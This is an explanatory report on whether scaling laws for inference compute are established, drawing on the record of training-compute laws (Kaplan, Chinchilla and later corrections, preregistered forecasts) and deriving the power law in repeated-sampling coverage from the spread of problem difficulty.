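# Scaling laws for inference compute: how well established they are, and what evidence would support them

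## What a scaling law for inference compute would say

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses each time it performs a task. It is separate from the compute used in training, which sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For years, developers improved their models mainly by putting more resources into training. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, they have also done so by letting models compute for longer on each question. Charts often show performance rising steadily with inference compute, and many people call this pattern a scaling law. Strictly, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from the resources used, including amounts outside the range used to fit it. The term comes from research on training, where such formulas relate compute to a model's prediction error.

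### What a token costs

A language model writes its output one token at a time, and a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. For every new token, the computer runs the network once, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each token takes roughly 2N + 2LTd operations, where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, T the length of the text in tokens and d the network's width. The 2N term covers the operations on the parameters, and the 2LTd term covers attention, the step in which the model relates the new token to the earlier text. The attention term grows as the text gets longer.

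Many current models have a large number of specialised blocks of parameters but run only a few for each token, so N should count only the active parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which Moonshot lists 104 billion as active. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes as a further-trained version of K3, so the same count should apply. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

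Suppose someone gives this model a hard problem 2,000 tokens long, and it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. Each token takes 2 × 104 billion, or 208 billion, operations, so the whole exchange takes about 1.1 × 10^16. The question costs less than half a cent, and the output costs 50 cents. If the model writes a million tokens instead, the output takes 2.1 × 10^17 operations and costs $10.

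That arithmetic leaves out attention. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which uses the 2N rule to compare models, notes that attention is already a noticeable share of the cost for 1,300-token answers from a model with 4 billion parameters. At greater lengths, it can be most of the cost. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which uses all 123 billion of its parameters for every token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the model must read 36 gigabytes of stored intermediate results from memory for each new token. By the paper's formula, attention then takes about 430 billion operations per token, compared with 246 billion for the parameters.

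The total compute used by plain attention over a long answer grows with the square of the answer's length. Newer designs reduce this compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. A chart with tokens on the horizontal axis therefore understates the growth in compute for long answers, by an amount that differs between models.

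Dollars are an even looser measure of compute. A provider's cost per token depends on how many requests it processes together, because they share the work of loading the parameters from memory. DeepSeek (2026) says that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs 16 billion parameters per output token, about a sixth of Kimi's count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives its off-peak price as 60 cents per million output tokens, which is about a seventeenth of Kimi's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, whose parameter count is not public.

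### Ways to spend more

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model reason for longer. Before it answers, the model writes out intermediate steps, checks them, and tries another approach when one fails. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three effort settings that control how much it reasons. Experimenters often set a token budget instead, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one attempt.

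A user can also run the model many times on the same problem and choose among the answers by majority vote or with a verifier, which is anything that checks an answer, such as unit tests, a proof checker or another model. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, distinguish models trained to judge the final answer from models trained to judge each step of the reasoning. Judging each step gives more precise feedback, but the training takes more labelling. Step-by-step judging also allows a guided search, in which the model writes several candidates for the next step, the verifier scores them, and the model continues from only the promising ones.

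These methods are hard to compare unless they use the same amount of compute, because a method can look better merely by using more. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counted two operations per parameter for the generating model and four for the verifier, to cover the overhead of calling it. For the guided search, it fixed each candidate step at 128 tokens. It then chose the number of steps and candidates, and separately the token budget for longer reasoning, so that each method used as much compute as writing and scoring two, four or eight complete answers.

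Inference compute is hardest to count for agents. An agent is a model that acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and rules for when to stop. It runs a program, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. The input to each model call includes the whole record of the job so far. Providers store the processed record and charge less for reusing it.

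Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each call adds 5,000 tokens of new material and produces a 1,000-token reply. In total, the model writes 100,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and processes almost 30 million again, including its own earlier replies. At Franzen's off-peak prices, the written tokens cost 6 cents, the new ones 7.5 cents and the repeated ones 8.9 cents. One experimenter could correctly report this run as 100,000 tokens and another as 30 million.

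Any of these totals can go into one long attempt (serial compute) or several independent attempts (parallel compute). *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) separates the total work from its depth, the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence. Reading the prompt adds one pass through the network to the depth, and each token the model writes adds another. A single attempt of a million tokens is a million passes deep, while a hundred parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each contain as many tokens but are only 10,000 passes deep. At 100 tokens per second per attempt, the long attempt takes almost three hours and the short ones finish in under two minutes. With plain attention, the short attempts together also need about a hundredth as many attention operations.

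The long attempt has the advantage that later steps can build on earlier ones. Paying more provides only limited extra serial speed. For example, Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster. The number of parallel attempts can keep growing as long as there are chips to run them. Large agent systems combine both approaches, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

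### What the vertical axis measures

Most charts of inference compute plot accuracy, the share of problems that the model answers correctly. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and it depends heavily on which problems are in the test.

Studies of repeated attempts often use pass@k, or coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Pass@k counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt was correct, so it matches what a user would get only where a reliable verifier exists. It also depends on the scaffold. On ZeroBench, a vision benchmark, Kimi reports a pass@5 for K3 of 23% without tools and 41% with them.

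Training laws instead predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token of an existing text. The loss is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39, and lower is better. Loss gives partial credit for every token, whereas a task usually counts as either solved or failed.

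A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Because it is expressed in minutes or hours, it has no fixed maximum.

### The shapes a curve can take

Charts of inference compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens is as wide as the step from 100,000 to a million. A straight line on such an axis means that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, so progress that looks steady on the chart requires ten times as much added compute with each step.

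Four shapes recur in the literature. The table gives an invented example of each, as percentage scores. All four pass through 20% at 10,000 tokens and 50% at a million. The costs are based on Kimi K3.1 Pro's price for output tokens.

| Tokens per problem | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.10 | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
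| Log-linear | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| Power law | 20 | 37 | 50 | 61 | 69 | 75 |
| S-curve | 20 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 80 | 89 |
| Curve with a ceiling | 20 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 59 |

In the log-linear row, each tenfold increase in tokens adds 15 points. In the power-law row, each tenfold increase removes 21% of the remaining errors, so the gains in points shrink. In the S-curve row, each tenfold increase doubles the odds of success, so the score rises slowly at the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The last row has a ceiling of 60%, and each tenfold increase halves the distance to it. The nearly flat stretch at the end is a plateau, the range in which more compute no longer raises the score.

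Someone who had tested only up to a million tokens could hardly tell these rows apart. At 100,000 tokens they differ by at most seven points, and on a test of 100 problems a score of 35% has a standard error of about five points. The log-linear row and the S-curve stay within two points of each other up to 100 million tokens. They must eventually diverge, because another tenfold increase beyond the last column would take the log-linear score to 110%.

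A curve can also follow a power law and still level off below 100%. The last row is a power law in the distance to 60% rather than to 100%, and only measurements close to 60% would show the difference. The same caution applies to training. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from their power laws at the largest scales they tried, but wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

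### Three claims under one name

People may mean any of three things by an inference scaling law. The weakest is that a model does better at some larger compute budget than at a smaller one. Testing the model at two budgets, on enough problems to rule out chance, can establish this. Ji and colleagues mean only this when they describe a test-time compute scaling effect.

The claim that scores improve along a stable curve as inference compute increases is stronger than the claim that more compute helps. For the stronger claim to hold, one formula has to fit the scores over a wide range of budgets, fit them better than other formulas do, and keep the same form when the model or the set of problems changes. Testing this requires many budgets and more than one model.

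The strongest claim is that the curve predicts results at budgets nobody has tried. Testing this means fitting the curve on small budgets, writing down the forecast, and then running the larger budgets. Every row of the table is a stable curve in which more compute helps, but a forecaster who chose the wrong row after seeing the first three columns could still miss by 36 points at a billion tokens.

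A scaling law for inference compute would matter to regulators because some of their rules use thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10^26. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained with less compute than such a threshold could, with heavy use of inference, match the performance of models above it. Its rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 10^27.

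This prediction is about untested budgets, and it depends on the exchange rate holding across four orders of magnitude. The research that Forethought cites puts the rate between 0.5 and 1, which would place the same model between 10^26 and 10^28. The essay also warns that many current methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, and a model stuck there would not get that far.

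Forecasters want to know how well a model could do with a large budget before anyone spends it, and when falling prices will make that performance widely affordable. If the curve reliably predicts results at larger budgets, they can use tests at $10 a problem to estimate performance at $10,000. Otherwise, even if more compute is known to help, they have to run the $10,000 test to find out how much.

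## The standard set by training-compute scaling laws

Developers routinely make forecasts of this kind for training compute. Before paying for a large training run, they train a series of small models, fit a formula to the models' losses and calculate the loss the large model should reach. The method dates from 2020. Researchers have since disputed it, corrected it and tested it on runs that had not finished, so its record shows what people can reasonably expect from a scaling law for inference.

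### The first power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They then measured each model's loss on text they had held back. When they limited one resource and kept the others plentiful, the loss L followed a power law in the scarce one:

- With N parameters, L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.
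- With D tokens of training text, L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095.
- With compute C, divided in the best way between model size and data, L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050. Here C is in petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89. But the pattern was very regular. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude and the parameter law over six. Changing the model's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

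The paper also recommended how to divide a compute budget, C, between model size and training data. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the scale at which their own laws must fail. Beyond that scale, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the amount of text involved. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing point at around 10^4 petaflop-days (roughly 10^24 operations), a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warn that these values could be off by a factor of ten either way.

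### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached different advice from larger experiments. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. First, they took the lowest loss that any of their training curves reached at each level of compute. Next, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each until they found the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

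L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b predicts the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text.

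All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. By that rule, Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, was far too large for the 300 billion tokens it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by using roughly Gopher's compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many training tokens. The table applies the formula to both models, with the exponents given to four decimal places (0.3392 and 0.2849).

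| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^a) | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Loss from limited text (B/D^b) | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Under the Chinchilla law, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.032 relative to Gopher's, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.079, so the law favors Chinchilla. Kaplan's combined formula for parameters and data favors Gopher, with a predicted loss of 1.71 against Chinchilla's 1.74. The two laws' losses refer to different text, so only their rankings of the models can be compared. When the models were tested, Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of The Pile, a large collection of text, and answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects,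 against Gopher's 60.0%.

This was a real but small test. The paper notes that it had only two comparable runs at large scale. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test text. A model a quarter of the size clearly needs about a quarter as much compute per token to run, which raised the separate question of how much training compute can replace a given amount of inference compute.

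### Why the numbers changed

The gap between the two recommendations grows with scale. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 implies a model 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 implies one 32 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each training step changes the parameters. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for every run.

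Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan's team had measured model size without the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the numbers the network works on and make up a large share of a tiny model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

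Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets, then corrected three things: the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warmup at the start of training, and optimizer settings that needed tuning for each model size. After these corrections, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's. They also found that careful decay of the learning rate, which Hoffmann's explanation relied on, was not essential.

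Kaplan's recommendation for model size had the wrong slope for larger models because of a mistake in how the experimenters counted, even though it followed a good straight line over many orders of magnitude.

Chinchilla's own fit also contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from the coloured dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They got

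L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The published paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The paper's confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 was a warning sign, because an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

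The faulty formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the 20 that Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula implies about 20. It also raises the predicted loss, from 1.92 to 1.97 for Chinchilla and by 0.10 for a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 200 trillion tokens. The corrected floor is 0.12 higher, but slightly smaller values for the other two terms offset part of that increase.

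Leaving the floor out of a formula matters even more. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to the five smallest models in Pythia, a public model family, and extended them to the three largest. The five smallest have up to 1.4 billion parameters. A plain power law, which has no floor, predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 too low. Adding a floor reduced the average forecasting error on one test of next-word prediction from 22% to 6% for models trained on one version of the data, and from 22% to 10% for models trained on the other.

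### Forecasts made before the result

The best evidence comes from forecasts recorded in advance, because a curve fitted after the event can always look good. The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, relating loss (L) to training compute (C), using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on internal code that OpenAI excluded from the training data. The forecast was highly accurate, but OpenAI published neither the compute nor the fitted constants, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

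Marin, an open project that publishes its models and training records, has done this more transparently. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the project registered a forecast for a run of 10^23 operations, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast, based on runs with 300 times less compute, came within 0.2% of the final loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 300-fold increase in compute should lower the loss by about 16%, so the error was much smaller than the change Marin was trying to predict.

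Later forecasts have been less accurate. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) reports a forecast loss of 2.252 for a second run with the same compute but a different design. The run finished with a lower loss, which is good for a developer but is still a forecasting error.

*Meta Models* (2026) scores forecasts for a third Marin run. The forecasts were frozen on 25 August 2026, when the run was about 4% complete. Marin's formula, fitted to four smaller runs, missed the next 14 loss measurements by an average of 0.058, or about 2.5% of the loss. A statistical model that was also given the run's first five measurements missed by an average of 0.022. Without those early measurements, the model's average error was 0.079, worse than the formula's. The run crashed at about 15%, so the forecasts of its final loss remain untested.

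### From loss to task scores

Few people care about loss for its own sake, and Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. For example, suppose a task needs 50 correct tokens in a row. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it succeeds 0.5% of the time. Raising that probability to 99% lowers the loss by only about 0.1 nats per token, but it raises the success rate to 61%.

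OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It fitted a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of tries. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task where earlier models had got worse as they grew, and wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict."

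Studies of many tasks support that caution. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models showed a clean trend, while another's followed a curve that changed direction. In one case, though, a trend was missing because the models covered too narrow a range of losses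 to show one.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall scores on two broad benchmarks rose with scale along a fairly smooth S-curve and were moderately predictable from training compute. Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict, though predictions still beat chance. A smooth average can also hide variation, even in loss. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests on mixed text give clean trends but obscure differences between the kinds of text in the mixture.

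Forecasters have responded by predicting task performance in two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, found that the standard power laws for loss could not accurately model task performance. Their method uses model size and the amount of training data to predict an intermediate loss, then converts that loss into a task score. Marin also uses a two-step method to forecast results on MMLU, HumanEval and a test of school mathematics. Each step adds error, and the second can fail even if the loss forecast is perfect.

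### Where the laws stand in 2026

Later work has kept the general shape, in which loss falls towards a floor as a power of parameters and data, but researchers still disagree about the exact formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's equations. On one large collection of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two had almost the same error on the most distant predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) adds batch size (the amount of text processed between parameter updates) and reports better forecasts than Chinchilla's at up to 1,000 times the compute used for fitting.

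The fitted constants apply only to a particular way of training. For example, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI company Magic, fits a curve to the company's own models, trained with 10^21 to 10^24 operations. Magic reports that its method matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on mathematical reasoning text kept out of training, with 127 times less compute. An older curve would have badly mispredicted the loss of Magic's models, even if both curves had the same shape.

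How carefully experimenters tune their models matters just as much. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no law. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, and with 256 they estimated one accurately. However, separate samples of 128 runs per size gave widely different estimates of the floor, and the fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it.

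Researchers have also found some of the conditions under which the laws fail. Many studies keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant, and *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that formulas fitted this way predict poorly at other ratios. At those other ratios, Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's explained 50%.

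Another condition is a shortage of new text. Almost all the evidence for the Chinchilla law comes from models trained on each piece of text at most once. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that when text is limited, the usual remedies of repeating it or enlarging the model eventually make the loss worse. They restored a steady power law in model size by using about 30 times the normal weight decay, which keeps parameters small.

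Researchers also have no agreed explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. Without a known mechanism, only further experiments can show how far a curve extends.

### Six tests for a scaling law

This history suggests six tests for any claimed law of inference compute.

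1. A fixed measured quantity: the experimenters measure the same thing, in the same way, at every budget. Changing the validation text was enough to reverse a comparison between training datasets.
2. A stated formula: they publish an equation with its fitted constants, and they compare it with plausible alternatives, including one with a floor or ceiling.
3. A range of several orders of magnitude: the data cover at least a thousandfold change in compute, because many different curves look alike over a shorter range.
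4. Successful forecasts outside the fitted range: someone records a prediction for a larger budget before seeing the result, and it comes true within a stated margin.
5. Independent replication: other people, with other models and their own code, find the same form and similar constants.
6. Known conditions of failure: the researchers can say when the curve will bend or break, and have checked some of those cases.

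Training scaling laws for loss clearly meet the standard for range and, if the text and its tokenization stay the same, for the measured quantity. They also meet it for forecasts. The best public result is Marin's, with an error of 0.2%, though the later runs show that accurate forecasts are not guaranteed.

Training-compute scaling laws pass the other three tests only in part. The power law with a floor is widely accepted, but rival equations do better than Chinchilla's on some data. Replications have confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, but reanalysis did not confirm the original constants. Repeated text, poor tuning and a fixed token ratio are known to make the laws fail, but nobody has established where the floor lies.

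Training-compute scaling laws have a much weaker record on task scores. Some forecasts have succeeded, but studies often measure different quantities, no single formula fits most tasks, and one group's trends don't reliably reappear in another group's experiments. Charts of inference compute also mostly plot task scores, so a claimed inference law has to predict the kind of measurement that training laws have predicted worst.

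## Repeated sampling: a power law and its explanation

The best-studied candidate for such a law comes from running a model many times on the same problem, which is the simplest way to use more inference compute. The score is coverage, or pass@k, which is easier to analyze than most task scores because elementary probability relates the result of k attempts to the result of one.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

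*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five benchmarks. GSM8K and the harder MATH consist of mathematical word problems. MiniF2F-MATH requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains real issues from GitHub projects, which the model must fix by editing the code.

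On the first four benchmarks, the team ran two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, 10,000 times on each problem. To limit the cost, they used only about 130 problems from each mathematics benchmark. For SWE-bench Lite, which needs more context than Llama 3 could handle, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with a scaffold. Each attempt was a full agent run, and they stopped at 250 per issue.

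Coverage rose steadily on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best system solved 43% in a single attempt. Some of the weakest models gained the most in proportion. The 160-million-parameter Pythia went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, and Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

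The MATH figures may include lucky guesses, because an attempt counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from the smaller Llama and found over 90% of it valid. They didn't check the small Pythia model's reasoning, so its 57% may include more lucky guesses.

Repeated sampling can also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. At equal compute, the smaller Llama always had higher coverage than the larger one on the three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests.

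To describe these curves, Brown and colleagues borrowed the form that OpenAI had used for GPT-4's pass rates on programming problems. With the signs arranged so that both constants are positive, it is

−log(coverage) = a·k^(−b)

where k is the number of attempts and the logarithm is natural. When coverage is high, the left side almost equals the share of problems still unsolved. At 99% coverage, for example, it is 0.01005. In that range the formula means that each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unsolved share by the same fraction, 10^(−b).

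*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives fitted constants for seven Pythia models on MATH. For the largest, with 12 billion parameters, a = 4.113 and b = 0.370. Those values give coverage of 1.6% at one attempt, 47% at 100 and 87% at 10,000.

The fit is good but not exact. For the 160-million-parameter model, the published constants give 0.14% at one attempt and 61% at 10,000, while the measured values are 0.27% and 57%. Brown and colleagues call their laws "not as exact as training scaling laws" and point to a clear misfit for the smaller Llama on MiniF2F-MATH. They also fitted each curve to the whole range of attempts, so their paper shows that the formula describes the data but does not test whether it predicts results that were not used in the fit.

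### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

There is something odd about finding a power law here. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance of failure falls exponentially. If p is 10%, every ten further attempts multiply the chance of failure by 0.35, from 35% after ten attempts to 12% after twenty and 4% after thirty. A power law falls much more slowly.

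Schaeffer and colleagues plotted Brown's Pythia results separately for each of the 128 MATH problems. Each problem followed an exponential curve, as it must if the attempts are independent, but the average across problems followed a power law.

The power law arises because the problems differ in difficulty. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose success rate per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and probably not those with p well below it. Coverage at 1,000 attempts therefore depends mostly on how many problems have a success rate below about one in a thousand, and coverage at 10,000 on how many are below one in ten thousand. If the number of problems with p below 1/k shrinks by the same fraction each time k grows tenfold, the average failure rate across problems follows a power law.

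The calculation takes only a few lines. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates across the problems, meaning that f(p)·dp is the share of problems with a success rate between p and p + dp. The expected share still unsolved after k attempts is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp, from p = 0 to 1.

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is negligible unless p is tiny, and for tiny p it is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C·p^(b−1) for some constants C and b. Substituting u = kp then gives

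U(k) ≈ C·k^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where the integral now runs from zero to infinity, and Γ(b), the gamma function, is a number that depends only on b. The unsolved share is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild regularity conditions. If −log(coverage) follows a power law with exponent b at large k, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1). When b is below 1, as in all the Pythia fits, the density rises without limit towards zero, so very hard problems are common.

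The simplest example is a set of problems whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density is then 1, which is p^0, so b should be 1. The expected fraction of problems left unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). Coverage is therefore 1 − 1/(k + 1), and at large k, ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved.

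Now suppose that half the problems have a success rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.001. Coverage is

½·(1 − 0.5^k) + ½·(1 − 0.999^k)

The model solves the easy half within about ten attempts. It then makes little progress until the number of attempts nears 1,000, when it solves most of the hard half. The table compares these two cases with a set in which every problem has a success rate of 10%, and with the fitted curve for the largest Pythia model.

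| Coverage (%) after | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem at p = 0.1 | 10 | 65 | 99.997 | 100 | 100 |
| p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 99.9 | 99.99 |
| Half at 0.5, half at 0.001 | 25 | 50 | 55 | 82 | 99.998 |
| Pythia-12B on MATH (fit) | 1.6 | 17 | 47 | 73 | 87 |

The two-group set does not follow a power law. In a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(coverage) by the same factor, but here the successive factors are 0.49, 0.88, 0.34 and about 0.0001. Fitting a power law to the first three columns gives forecasts of 70% at 1,000 attempts and 79% at 10,000, which are too low by 12 and 21 points.

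A set without very hard problems doesn't follow a power law either. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, every problem has at least a 0.1 chance of being solved per attempt, so the share still unsolved after k attempts falls at least as fast as 0.9^k.

Real benchmarks contain many hard problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the smaller Llama's attempts on MATH, where its average success rate per attempt was 27%. The actual success rates give 61% coverage after ten attempts, compared with 96% if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Even so, Brown and colleagues found that 10,000 attempts solved all but two.

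### What the exponent describes

This explanation derives the form of the coverage law, whereas training laws have no such derivation. But it assumes a particular spread of problem difficulty without explaining where that spread comes from. The exponent depends on both the model and the set of problems. Removing every problem that a model solves less than once in a hundred attempts would make the same model approach full coverage exponentially. Adding a batch of nearly impossible problems would flatten the curve.

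Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why benchmarks might have the spread of difficulty that produces a power law. Designers deliberately include problems from fairly easy to very hard, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking pattern such as a power law than a messy one. Neither reason applies to the tasks in someone's job, so we can't infer much from an exponent measured on MATH about how repeated attempts would help there.

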